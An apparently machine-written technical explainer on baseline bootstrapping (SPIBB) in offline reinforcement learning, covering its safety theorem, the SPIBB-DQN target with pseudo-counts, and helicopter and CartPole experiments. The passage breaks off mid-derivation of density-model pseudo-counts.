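# Baseline bootstrapping in deep offline reinforcement learning with pseudo-counts and uncertainty estimates

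## Baseline bootstrapping with exact counts, and why counting fails in large state spaces

Baseline bootstrapping is a technique in offline reinforcement learning (called "batch" reinforcement learning in older papers), which trains a decision-making policy from a fixed dataset of past interactions. The technique needs an existing policy, the baseline, which is usually also the policy that collected the data. The new policy departs from the baseline only where there are enough data to judge a change. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) introduced the method, known as SPIBB. The paper targets settings where a bad update does harm for a long time before anyone can correct it, such as software on many devices that nobody can patch quickly, or crop management and clinical tests, where outcomes take years to appear.

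### Markov decision processes and offline data

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state $s$. The agent takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r$, and the environment moves to a next state $s'$ with a probability $P(s'|s,a)$ that depends only on $s$ and $a$. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward $t$ steps ahead is weighted by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The performance of a policy $\pi$ in a process $M$, written $\rho(\pi, M)$, is the expected discounted sum of rewards from the starting state.

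Most algorithms work through the Q-function. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which ties the value of each pair to the values of the pairs that can come next:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a'|s')\, Q^\pi(s',a')$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the average reward. An offline learner knows neither $R$ nor $P$. It has a dataset of transitions $(s, a, r, s')$, from which it can count how often each state-action pair occurs, $N(s,a)$, and how often each pair leads to each next state, $N(s,a,s')$. The simplest estimate of the process takes these frequencies at face value, as Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, spell out:

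$$\hat P(s'|s,a) = \frac{N(s,a,s')}{N(s,a)}, \qquad \hat R(s,a) = \text{mean reward observed after } (s,a)$$

If an action occurs eight times in a state and leads to the same next state six times, the estimated probability of that transition is 0.75. The estimated model, $\hat M$, is the original process with these estimates in place of the true probabilities. It does not record how many observations each estimate is based on, whether eight or eight thousand.

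### Why the greedy policy fails

The obvious approach is to find the best policy for $\hat M$, which Laroche and colleagues call Basic RL. Q-learning run over the dataset until it converges gives the same policy. Each update takes the maximum of the estimated Q-values over the available actions, and this causes trouble. An estimate from one or two observations is as likely to be too high as too low, but taking the maximum favors the estimates that are too high.

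Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, isolate the effect in a problem with a single state and a single decision. The noise in each reward has a standard deviation of 1, so the average reward of an action seen $N$ times has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{N}$. Suppose one action has an expected reward of 0.5 and appears 100 times in the data, while another has an expected reward of 0 and appears once. The worse action then has the higher average about 31 per cent of the time. With ten such actions, each seen once, at least one has a higher average than the good action in about 97 per cent of datasets, and the greedy policy then picks a bad action only because its count is small.

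An online agent would correct this error by trying the overrated action and getting a lower return than expected, but an offline agent cannot try it. Over many steps the error also spreads, because the inflated value of one state enters the Bellman update of the states before it. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) still treats this mechanism as the central difficulty of the field. According to Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, a naive method may need a dataset that is informative about the value of every policy, including the bad ones, to guarantee a near-optimal choice.

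Laroche and colleagues measured the failure on a five-by-five grid with four moves. A move goes in the requested direction 75 per cent of the time, slips to each side 10 per cent of the time, and goes backwards 5 per cent of the time. Reaching the far corner earns a reward of 1. The baseline's performance was 0.4 and the best possible was 0.6. They repeated the procedure (draw a dataset, train, evaluate) 100,000 times. Basic RL beat the baseline on average, but its average did not rise steadily with more data and stayed well short of the optimum, because a sizeable share of runs produced catastrophic policies.

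An average hides such runs, so work on safe improvement also reports the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the mean performance over a given percentage of the worst runs. The 1% CVaR of 100,000 runs is the mean of the worst 1,000. Basic RL had a poor CVaR, at times even with very large datasets. In *More for Less*, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) ran 1,000 repetitions for each dataset size on three benchmarks. On all three, the CVaR of Basic RL also fell well below the baseline for several dataset sizes.

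Basic RL can behave erratically on a large dataset even when the grid has only 100 state-action pairs. Laroche and colleagues attribute this to the baseline taking some actions so rarely that a few pairs appear only once or twice, however long it runs. A second experiment supports their explanation. When a uniformly random policy collected the data instead, Basic RL lost its erratic behaviour and became safe at 100 trajectories. Its safety therefore depends on the count of each pair rather than the size of the dataset.

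### The SPIBB rule

SPIBB acts on that count directly. The user sets a threshold $N_\wedge$, the number of observations a pair needs before the policy may change there. All pairs with a count below the threshold form the bootstrapped set, $\mathfrak{B}$. In each state the new policy copies the baseline's probability for every action in $\mathfrak{B}$. It adds up the baseline's probabilities for the remaining, well-sampled actions and gives the whole sum to whichever of them has the highest estimated Q-value:

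$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \text{ well sampled}} Q(s,a), \qquad \pi(a^*|s) = \sum_{a \text{ well sampled}} \pi_b(a|s)$$

Here $\pi_b$ is the baseline and $a^*$ is the action that receives the sum. Every other well-sampled action gets a probability of 0.

The following example has one state, four actions and a threshold of $N_\wedge = 5$. The Q-values and probabilities come from an illustration by Laroche and colleagues, who mark the first and fourth actions as under-sampled but give no counts. The counts below were added here to match those marks.

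| Action | Estimated Q | Baseline probability | Count | In bootstrapped set? | SPIBB | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | yes | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 8 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 6 | no | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.2 | 4 | yes | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A greedy policy would put all its probability on action 4, whose high estimated value is based on four observations. SPIBB keeps the baseline's probabilities of 0.2 for action 4 and 0.1 for action 1. It assigns the remaining 0.7, which the baseline split between actions 2 and 3, to action 3. This raises the estimated value of the state from 2.6 under the baseline to 3.0. The greedy policy's estimated value is 4.0, so if the estimate for action 4 is correct, SPIBB misses most of the possible gain.

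The rule can change the policy in a state only if at least two actions there are well sampled, because a single well-sampled action just gets its own baseline probability back.

The algorithm starts from the baseline, computes its Q-function in $\hat M$, and applies the rule in every state. Because Q-values depend on what the policy does later, the algorithm then computes the new policy's Q-function and applies the rule again, repeating until the policy stops changing. Laroche and colleagues prove that this converges to the best policy in $\hat M$ among policies that copy the baseline on $\mathfrak{B}$. If the threshold $N_\wedge$ is 0, the method is Basic RL, and if it is infinite, the method reproduces the baseline.

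The last column of the table shows a variant from the same paper, which may lower the probability of an under-sampled action but may not raise it. It goes through the actions from the highest Q-value to the lowest, gives each under-sampled action its baseline probability, and assigns all the remaining probability to the first well-sampled action. Action 4 gets 0.2, action 3 gets 0.8, and nothing remains for action 1. The expected value under the same estimates is 3.2. The variant prevents the dangerous error of moving towards an action that merely looks good. However, action 1 may be a good action with two unlucky observations, and dropping it could then leave the policy worse than the baseline.

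For that reason the variant has no safety guarantee, and *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) classes it as a heuristic. But in experiments by Laroche and colleagues, it did better than the strict rule in most scenarios, both on average and on bad runs. The strict rule did slightly better when a random policy collected the data. They attribute the variant's usual advantage to a bias in the data, since a baseline tends to take better-than-average actions and a random policy doesn't.

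### The safety theorem

Safe policy improvement means producing a policy that, with high probability, performs at least as well as the baseline up to a stated tolerance. Two numbers make this precise: the tolerance $\zeta$ and the permitted probability of failure $\delta$. The theorem for the strict rule is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true performance of the new policy is no more than $\zeta$ below that of the baseline, where

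$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2|S|\ln 2 + 2\ln(2|S||A|/\delta)}{N_\wedge}} \; - \; \Big(\rho(\pi,\hat M) - \rho(\pi_b,\hat M)\Big)$$

$V_{max}$ is an upper limit on the size of the discounted return, and $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. This version of the formula is from the paper's appendix, with the logarithm of a product written as a sum. In the main text, the logarithm is outside the square root, but Wienhöft and colleagues and *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (2023) restate the formula with it inside.

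The first term bounds the error from relying on the estimated model, and it shrinks as one over the square root of the threshold. The bracketed term is the new policy's improvement over the baseline in the estimated model, which can be computed without new trials. If that improvement is larger than the first term, $\zeta$ is negative and the theorem guarantees a gain over the baseline in the true environment.

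An earlier result by Petrik and colleagues had a similar form but required every state-action pair in the dataset to reach the necessary count. SPIBB applies this requirement only to the pairs where the policy may change, and it follows the baseline on all the others. The user can therefore choose $N_\wedge$ without needing a dataset in which every pair reaches it.

The formula gives very large values for $N_\wedge$. Wienhöft and colleagues consider a case with 100 states, four actions, $V_{max} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.95$, $\delta = 0.1$ and a tolerance of 0.1. Their own tighter bounds still require more than 10 million observations per state-action pair, and the formula above requires about 100 million, ignoring any estimated improvement. Practitioners therefore set $N_\wedge$ by hand, and the formula then determines the tolerance. The grid experiments used values such as 5, 20 and 100.

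The theorem also measures the new policy's safety only relative to a baseline that is assumed to be safe, and does not limit how often the new policy enters a dangerous state, as Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) point out in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The proof assumes that the set of states is finite and that the baseline itself collected the data.

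### Three meanings of "bootstrapping"

In SPIBB, to bootstrap is to fall back on the baseline. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) define "bootstrap to" as "follow" in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*. The same literature also uses the word for Bradley Efron's statistical method of resampling a dataset many times to see how much an estimate varies. Some rival methods for safe policy improvement use this method to put a lower limit on a policy's return.

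In reinforcement learning generally, bootstrapping means updating one value estimate from another, as when an algorithm moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Jin and colleagues use this sense to explain how errors spread from one iteration to the next. A Q-learning version of SPIBB bootstraps in two of the three senses, because its value targets contain other value estimates and its policy falls back on the baseline.

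### Counts in large state spaces

Everything so far depends on $N(s,a)$, which is informative on a grid of 25 squares but not in most practical problems. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, encountered this problem in Atari video games, where the state is an image and an agent rarely sees exactly the same one twice. The exact count of a newly met state is almost always zero, whether the state is unlike anything seen before or differs from a familiar one by a few pixels. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the same reason for abandoning exact counts in worlds much bigger than the agent.

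Counting works even less well when states are continuous. Laroche and colleagues also studied a simulated helicopter whose state consists of two positions and two velocities, with random noise on all four, so the chance that any exact state recurs is zero. Dividing the space into cells allows repeat visits, but the counts stay low. Ten intervals per variable make 10,000 cells, and the helicopter has nine actions, which gives 90,000 cell-action pairs. The datasets contain 10,000 to 30,000 transitions, or an average of at most one observation for every three pairs. Coarser cells would raise the counts but would also treat quite different situations as the same.

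Unless states are grouped into cells, every pair in the dataset has a count of one and every other pair has a count of zero. At $N_\wedge = 5$, every pair is bootstrapped, so the new policy is the baseline. Under the strict rule, lowering the threshold to 1 still returns the baseline, because each recorded state then has only one well-sampled action, which keeps its baseline probability. At a threshold of 0, no pair is bootstrapped and the method is Basic RL. Exact counts allow no setting in between, so SPIBB cannot learn from the data without giving up its protection.

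## Training a Q-network with the bootstrapped target: SPIBB-DQN

SPIBB-DQN adapts the method to large and continuous state spaces. A neural network replaces the table of Q-values, and a pseudo-count, which estimates how often a state-action pair or similar pairs occur in the data, replaces the exact count. Laroche and colleagues used a simple pseudo-count that sums the similarity between a pair and every recorded pair with the same action. Similarity falls with the distance between the two states. The threshold $N_\wedge$ applies to this sum, so a threshold of 8 means a total similarity of 8 rather than eight visits.

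### Deep Q-networks

DQN, short for deep Q-network, is a form of Q-learning that Mnih and colleagues developed for video games. The network takes a state as input and returns one Q-value for each action. At each training step the algorithm draws a small batch of recorded transitions and computes a target for each, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

$$y_j = r_j + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s'_j, a')$$

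It then adjusts the network's weights to bring $Q(s_j,a_j)$ closer to $y_j$. If the episode ended with that transition, the target is the reward alone.

The target contains the network's own estimates, so each update to the network would also shift the targets. To keep them steady, DQN computes them with a frozen copy of the network, called the target network, and refreshes the copy only occasionally. Double DQN, a later refinement, picks the best next action with the current network and estimates its value with the target network, which reduces the bias towards overestimated actions.

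An online DQN agent keeps adding new experience to its stored transitions. The offline version is the same, except that it samples from the fixed dataset. It shares the weakness of Basic RL, because its target maximizes over every action, however rare the action is in the data.

The network also adds error because it returns a value for every action in every state, and no data correct the values it extrapolates. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) call this extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. With a table, the user can instead set the value of an untried action to the worst possible return, as Laroche and colleagues did for Basic RL.

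### The new target

SPIBB-DQN changes only the value of the next state. DQN uses the value of the action with the highest estimate. SPIBB-DQN uses the highest expected value that any permitted policy can reach, where $\Pi_b$ is the set of policies that copy the baseline on the bootstrapped set $\mathfrak{B}$:

$$y_j = r_j + \gamma \max_{\pi \in \Pi_b} \sum_{a'} \pi(a'|s'_j)\, Q(s'_j,a')$$

Finding this maximum takes no search. Every permitted policy has the same probabilities for the under-sampled actions, and the remaining probability adds the most value on the well-sampled action with the highest Q-value. The target therefore becomes

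$$y_j = r_j + \gamma \sum_{a' : (s'_j,a') \in \mathfrak{B}} \pi_b(a'|s'_j)\, Q(s'_j,a') + \gamma \Big( \sum_{a' : (s'_j,a') \notin \mathfrak{B}} \pi_b(a'|s'_j) \Big) \max_{a' : (s'_j,a') \notin \mathfrak{B}} Q(s'_j,a')$$

The first term of the target is the recorded reward. The second is the sum of the Q-values of the under-sampled actions, each weighted by its baseline probability. The third is the highest Q-value among the well-sampled actions, multiplied by the baseline's total probability for those actions. In a state with no well-sampled actions, the third term is zero and the target uses the baseline's expected value.

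Suppose the next state is the four-action example from the previous section, in which actions 1 and 4 have too few observations. Each product in the table is an action's probability times its Q-value. The last column repeats the calculation with an estimate of 9 for action 4, which is off by 5.

| Rule | Calculation | Next-state value | Value if action 4 has an estimate of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 1 × 4 | 4.0 | 9.0 |
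| Variant that may lower under-sampled actions | 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| SPIBB-DQN | 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.7 × 3 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Baseline | 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 | 2.6 | 3.6 |

Before discounting, DQN carries the whole error of 5 back to the preceding state. SPIBB-DQN carries back an error of 1, because the baseline takes action 4 a fifth of the time. The new target reduces the effect of a bad estimate most for actions that the baseline rarely takes, which are often the ones with few observations.

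The formula in *SPIBB-DQN*, a short companion paper by Laroche and Tachet des Combes, produces an update from every recorded transition, including those that start from an under-sampled pair. The threshold only determines which actions at the next state can compete for the maximum. The paper summarises the method more restrictively, as applying the Bellman update only to well-sampled pairs.

The extreme thresholds work as they do with exact counts. At $N_\wedge = 0$, the second term vanishes, the baseline's probabilities in the third term add up to 1, and the target is that of plain DQN. At $N_\wedge = \infty$, the third term vanishes, and the target is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state under the baseline. The network then learns the baseline's value, and the policy copies the baseline. *Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which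 applies SPIBB-DQN to the angle of mobile-network antennas, concludes that the threshold must be large enough for safety and small enough to allow improvement.

### The same fixed point in finite problems

In a finite problem with exact counts, this target leads to the same result as the model-based algorithm. Laroche and colleagues prove that its only fixed point, the set of Q-values that further updates leave unchanged, is the Q-function of the policy that SPIBB finds by planning in the estimated model $\hat M$.

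The argument rests on averages. A pair $(s,a)$ that occurs $N(s,a)$ times has that many targets, and the value that fits them best is their mean. Averaging over the recorded rewards and next states gives exactly the estimates in $\hat M$, so the mean target is

$$\hat R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s'|s,a) \max_{\pi \in \Pi_b} \sum_{a'} \pi(a'|s')\, Q(s',a')$$

Setting this equal to $Q(s,a)$ gives the Bellman equation in $\hat M$ for the best policy that copies the baseline on $\mathfrak{B}$.

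There is only one solution because the weights on the next-state values add up to 1. If two tables of Q-values differ by at most $d$, their targets differ by at most $\gamma d$. Each round of updates therefore multiplies the largest gap by at most $\gamma$, so any two starting tables converge to the same values. The exception is a state-action pair with no observations, which has no targets to average and so keeps the value the user gave it.

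A neural network does not satisfy the conditions of this theorem. Adjusting its value for one state-action pair also changes its values for others, so it may not reach the mean target for any of them. Pseudo-counts are also only estimates. Nadjahi and colleagues acknowledge that there are no theoretical safety guarantees with function approximation, so the case for SPIBB-DQN depends on experiments.

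### Training and acting, step by step

The procedure has five steps.

1. **Collect a dataset with the baseline.** The algorithm also needs the baseline's probability for every action in any state, including the actions that the baseline did not take. If the baseline is unknown, a model of it can stand in. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimated it from the recorded actions and report little loss of performance.
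2. **Compute the pseudo-counts.** The target needs a pseudo-count for every action at every next state. With 10,000 transitions and nine actions, that means up to 90,000 of them.
3. **Fix the bootstrapped set.** It contains every pair with a pseudo-count below $N_\wedge$. The dataset does not change during training, so neither does this set. The same pseudo-counts also serve for other thresholds.
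4. **Train the network on the new target.** Laroche and colleagues used both a target network and double DQN. The only maximum in the SPIBB-DQN target runs over well-sampled actions, so that is where double DQN applies.
5. **Act with the constrained policy.** In each state, apply the SPIBB rule to the network's Q-values and draw an action from the resulting probabilities.

The fifth step is easy to get wrong because a normal DQN agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. Doing so here would remove the protection, and in the example state the agent would take the under-sampled action 4 every time.

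To act, the agent also needs a pseudo-count for every action in each state it meets. Most of these states are new, so their pseudo-counts cannot be computed in advance. A deployed SPIBB-DQN agent therefore needs the network, the baseline and a pseudo-count estimator. The distance-based estimator needs the whole dataset, and each decision takes longer as the dataset grows. This is a burden for software that runs on many separate devices, one of the settings that motivated the method.

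The experiments used a small network with three hidden layers of 32, 128 and 32 units. Training made 2,000 passes over the dataset in batches of 32 transitions, or 625,000 updates for a dataset of 10,000 transitions. A run of that size took about an hour on one graphics card. Training took 25 minutes, and computing pseudo-counts and evaluation took most of the rest. The paper's code is in the GitHub repository *SPIBB-DQN* by rems75, where the option `minimum_count` sets the threshold.

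### The helicopter task

Laroche and colleagues tested the method on a simulated helicopter that moves in a square. Its state consists of two positions between 0 and 1 and two velocities between −1 and 1. Each episode starts with a random velocity at a random point in the lower left, where both positions are below one third.

The agent chooses backward, zero or forward thrust along each of the two dimensions, which gives nine actions. A step lasts 0.1 units of time. Along each dimension, with position $p$, velocity $v$ and thrust $a \in \{-1,0,1\}$, the state changes as follows:

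$$p \leftarrow p + 0.1\,v + 0.005\,a + \text{noise}, \qquad v \leftarrow v + 0.1\,a + \text{noise}$$

The noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.025 for position and 0.05 for velocity. This is large compared with the agent's influence. One step of thrust changes the velocity by 0.1, only two standard deviations of the noise, and the position in that step by a fifth of a standard deviation.

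All rewards before the end of an episode are zero. If either velocity leaves its permitted range, the motor melts and the reward is −1. If the helicopter leaves the square, the reward ranges from −1 for exits far from the upper-right corner to 10 for exits close to it. Training used a discount factor of 0.9, but the reported scores are undiscounted.

To make a baseline, Laroche and colleagues trained a DQN agent online, stopped before it converged, and applied a softmax to its Q-values. The softmax gives every action some probability, and gives higher-valued actions more. SPIBB-DQN depends on this randomness because a baseline that always took the same action in a given state would leave no data on the alternatives, and the strict rule could not shift any probability between actions.

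The main experiment used datasets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 transitions, with 20 datasets of each size. On each dataset, 15 policies were trained per threshold, which gives 300 runs for each combination of dataset size and threshold. Each policy was then tested in the simulator for 10,000 steps.

### Results on the helicopter

Plain DQN did much worse than the baseline. Its mean score at 10,000 transitions was about −0.5, and its 10%-CVaR, which measures performance on the worst runs, was −1, the lowest possible score. SPIBB-DQN had a higher mean than the baseline at every threshold from $N_\wedge = 1$ upwards, but a higher 10%-CVaR only from $N_\wedge = 8$ upwards.

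The baseline is the same policy in every run, and its CVaR is below its mean only because the number of test steps is limited, so some evaluations score low by chance. The same evaluation error affects the trained policies, so the fair comparison is between their CVaR and the baseline's.

The 10%-CVaR of 300 runs is the mean of the worst 30. Each dataset has 15 runs, so those 30 could all come from two unfavourable datasets. The 300 runs cover only 20 datasets of each size, so they give limited evidence of how SPIBB-DQN performs on an unfavourable one.

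Nadjahi and colleagues repeated the comparison on smaller datasets, again with 300 runs. The baseline had a mean score of 2.30 and a 10%-CVaR of 1.59. The table gives each algorithm's mean score, followed by its 10%-CVaR. It also includes RaMDP, a competing algorithm that subtracts a penalty from rewards supported by little data.

| Transitions | SPIBB-DQN | RaMDP | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.74 / 1.91 | not reported | −0.91 / −1.00 |
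| 3,000 | 3.19 / 2.37 | 0.85 / −0.70 | −0.72 / −1.00 |
| 6,000 | 3.30 / 2.41 | not reported | 0.07 / −1.00 |
| 10,000 | 3.39 / 2.46 | 3.21 / 1.65 | 0.22 / −1.00 |

SPIBB-DQN beat the baseline on both measures with as few as 1,000 transitions. From 3,000 transitions on, its average over the worst tenth of runs was higher than the baseline's overall mean. These results use the best setting of each algorithm, identified using a simulator. Someone with only a dataset could not choose a threshold this way.

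Part of DQN's problem is that its training is unstable even on a fixed dataset. In a preliminary test, Laroche and colleagues trained it repeatedly on the same 10,000 transitions, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the order of the training batches. The resulting networks and their policies were very different, even though the dataset was a favourable one, with a mean DQN score of 1.7. SPIBB-DQN gave stable results on the same data for $N_\wedge \geq 4$, and the companion paper reports that its 1%-CVaR was also good there.

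A further experiment varied the noise up to twice its normal level, using the same baseline and 10,000 training transitions from each version of the task. DQN did badly throughout. As the noise fell, the baseline's performance improved quickly and became harder to beat, so SPIBB-DQN was less useful. With more noise, the helicopter was too erratic for any policy to aim well, but SPIBB-DQN still improved on the baseline at thresholds of 5 and 10.

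Laroche and colleagues conclude that the method handles randomness in the environment well. DQN's poor results at low noise also indicate that unlucky samples are not its only problem. Extrapolation error is a plausible second cause, since it does not depend on noise in the transitions, but this experiment does not separate the two causes.

### The reward-penalty rival

RaMDP stands for reward-adjusted Markov decision process, a method from Petrik and colleagues. It has no policy constraint and needs no baseline during training. It deducts an amount that shrinks as the pseudo-count $\tilde N$ grows, and otherwise trains like DQN:

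$$y_j = r_j - \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{\tilde N(s_j,a_j)}} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s'_j,a')$$

The user sets $\kappa$, the size of the penalty. On the grid from the previous section, RaMDP did well at $\kappa = 0.003$, but at 0.002 it behaved like Basic RL and at 0.004 it avoided the goal. On the helicopter, Laroche and colleagues found no value that worked. The companion paper covers values from 0.001 to 1,000, with 75 runs each. RaMDP did slightly better than DQN but stayed far below the baseline.

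One likely reason is that the penalty applies only to recorded pairs, while the maximum includes actions that have no data near the next state. No recorded transition lowers the values of those actions, so an extrapolated value can still be the maximum. SPIBB-DQN excludes such actions from the maximum at any positive threshold.

RaMDP did not always fail in the later experiments by Nadjahi and colleagues. It was still far below the baseline with 3,000 transitions, but with 10,000 it beat the baseline clearly on the mean (3.21 against 2.30) and marginally on the CVaR (1.65 against 1.59). They do not explain the change from the earlier result. Their DQN score at the same dataset size also differs from the earlier one, at 0.22 instead of −0.5, so details of the implementation or evaluation evidently affect the results. SPIBB-DQN's advantage holds in both papers on small datasets and in bad runs,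 but its lead over a well-tuned RaMDP on the mean can be small.

### CartPole, Pendulum and Atari

The companion paper adds a second task, CartPole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Laroche and Tachet des Combes again made the baseline by applying a softmax to the Q-values of a trained policy. They then made the task harder by replacing the agent's choice with a random action half the time. Each dataset had 10,000 transitions.

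The baseline scored about 78 under these conditions. SPIBB-DQN scored above 90, a gain of at least 15 per cent, without falling below the baseline on bad runs. DQN scored 33, with a 10%-CVaR of 13. The algorithms rank in the same order as on the helicopter task, here in a task that the authors did not design. But both tasks are very noisy, and the helicopter results indicate that the method helps most when there is a lot of noise.

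On Pendulum, another standard control task, the paper reports only marginal improvements and gives no figures. It leaves Atari games to future work because images would require adapting existing pseudo-count techniques to offline data. The distance between two states is a reasonable measure of similarity when a state consists of a few positions and velocities. It is a poor measure for images, because a change in a few pixels can matter more to the game than a change in many. The 2019 experiments therefore show that the new target works when a good pseudo-count is easy to define, but they don't establish how well it works otherwise.

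### The claim to be first

Laroche and colleagues describe SPIBB-DQN as, to the best of their knowledge, the first neural-network algorithm that trains "efficiently and reliably" on a fixed dataset. Fujimoto and colleagues presented BCQ at the same conference, the 2019 International Conference on Machine Learning, and neither paper cites the other. BCQ restricts the policy to actions similar to those in the data, and Fujimoto and colleagues call it the first deep algorithm for continuous control that can learn from arbitrary fixed datasets.

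The claims cover different kinds of problem, since SPIBB-DQN chooses from a small set of actions, while the BCQ experiments use simulated robots with continuous actions. BCQ matched or beat the policy that collected the data in every task, with datasets of up to a million transitions, and it did not need to know that policy's probabilities. The broad version of the SPIBB-DQN claim is therefore too strong, because BCQ has at least as good a claim to learning reliably from fixed data, and on more complex tasks.

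The conclusion of the SPIBB paper contains a narrower claim, that SPIBB-DQN is the first deep offline algorithm to allow policy improvement "in a safe manner". This is easier to defend if safety means at least matching a known baseline, both on average and in bad runs. Laroche and colleagues designed their algorithm for this purpose and measured it with the CVaR of hundreds of runs, whereas Fujimoto and colleagues report average performance. Even the narrower claim is supported by only two small simulated tasks.

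## Estimating visit counts from similarity and density models

A pseudo-count depends on a judgement about which recorded situations are alike. In the SPIBB-DQN estimator, the similarity of two states falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 as the Euclidean (straight-line) distance $d$ between them grows:

$$\tilde N(s,a) = \sum_{j \,:\, a_j = a} \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d(s,s_j)}{w}\right)$$

The width $w$ is the distance at which similarity reaches zero. A record of the identical state adds 1 to the count, a record at distance $w/2$ adds 0.5, and records at distance $w$ or more add nothing.

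### Two published widths

The papers differ on the width $w$. Laroche and colleagues write the similarity as $\max(0, 1-d)$, a width of 1. For the same helicopter task, the companion paper by Laroche and Tachet des Combes and the paper by Nadjahi and colleagues both give $\max(0, 1-5d)$, a width of 0.2. Simão and colleagues treat the width as a free parameter. The README for Laroche and Tachet des Combes' code does not mention it.

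The difference can decide whether the policy may change. Take a state-action pair with five neighbours in the data, all with the same action:

| Distance to neighbour | Similarity, $1-d$ | Similarity, $1-5d$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| **Pseudo-count** | **3.8** | **1.5** |

At a threshold of $N_\wedge = 3$, the wide version trusts the pair and the narrow version puts it in the bootstrapped set.

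The 2019 conference paper and its companion describe the same helicopter results at the same thresholds, so one of the two formulas is probably a misprint. A rough calculation favours the narrower one, $1-5d$. If 10,000 transitions were spread evenly across the helicopter's state space and its nine actions, each action would have about 1,111. A state in the middle of the space would then have a pseudo-count of about 190 with a width of 1, and about 0.4 with a width of 0.2. Even in a corner, a width of 1 would give about 17. At that width, thresholds from 1 to 10 would bootstrap almost nothing, yet they made a large difference in the experiments. Real data cluster around the baseline's usual routes, so these figures are only orders of magnitude, but $1-5d$ is the better starting point for reproducing the experiments.

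The gap is this large because the helicopter's state has four variables, so cutting the width to a fifth cuts the volume it covers to $1/5^4$, or 1/625, of what it was. A threshold is therefore meaningful only for a given width.

Euclidean distance also gives a difference of 0.1 in velocity the same weight as a difference of 0.1 in position, although velocities in this task span twice the range. Recording velocity in different units would change every pseudo-count without changing the data. The user has to scale each variable by how much it affects the outcome, which takes some knowledge of the task.

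The sum also doesn't show how close the recorded states are to the one being evaluated. Three records of the identical state give a pseudo-count of 3, but so do ten records at a distance of 0.7 times the width, even though none of those ten shows the action being tried in that exact state.

### The cost of comparing everything with everything

Laroche and colleagues report that computing the pseudo-counts for 10,000 transitions takes about 20 minutes, and that the time grows with the square of the dataset's size. A million transitions, the size of many offline datasets, is 100 times as many, so the same code would take 10,000 times as long, or roughly 139 days.

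Better code would make this much faster. Comparing 10,000 next states with 10,000 recorded states requires 100 million distance calculations. Taking 20 minutes means computing only about 83,000 per second, far below what a graphics card can do. A spatial index could also skip records farther away than the width, though this works well with four variables and poorly with hundreds.

### Counts from a density model

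SPIBB-DQN uses the distance formula to avoid what Laroche and Tachet des Combes call "costly and often finicky" estimators from research on exploration. In that research, an agent gets a bonus for visiting states with low counts. Bellemare and colleagues introduced the pseudo-count for this purpose and derived it from a density model, which assigns a probability to every possible state after training on the states seen so far.

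Let $p$ be the model's probability for a state now, and $p'$ its probability after training on that state one more time. If the model were a simple tally, $p$ would be the state's count $N$ divided by the total $n$, and one more observation would add 1 to both:

$$p = \frac{N}{n}, \qquad p' = \frac{N+1}{n+1}$$

The pseudo-count comes from assuming that these equations hold for any density model and solving them for the two unknowns. Substituting $N = pn$ into the second equation gives $p'(n+1) = pn + 1$, so

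$$n = \frac{1-p'}{p'-p}, \qquad N = \frac{p\,(1-p')}{p'-p}$$

A state seen 3 times in 100 observations has $p = 3/100$ and $p' = 4/101$. The difference $p'-p$ is $97/10{,}100$ and $1-p'$ is $97/101$, so $n = 100$ and $N = 3$, which match the actual counts.

The formula depends on the relative change in the model's probability for an image, which is much larger for a strange image than for a familiar one. Simply multiplying $p$ by the size of the dataset fails for images, because the probability of any particular image is minute. Suppose a model trained on a million frames raises its probability for a frame from $1.0 \times 10^{-12}$ to $1.5 \times 10^{-12}$. The formula gives a count of 2, whereas multiplying $p$ by a million gives one millionth.

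The same property makes the count depend on how fast the model learns. With $p = 0.03$, a rise to 0.05 gives a pseudo-count of 1.4, and a rise to 0.031 gives 29. Consider a model that moves its probabilities a constant fraction $\alpha$ towards each new observation. Then $p' = (1-\alpha)p + \alpha$, and the formula reduces to

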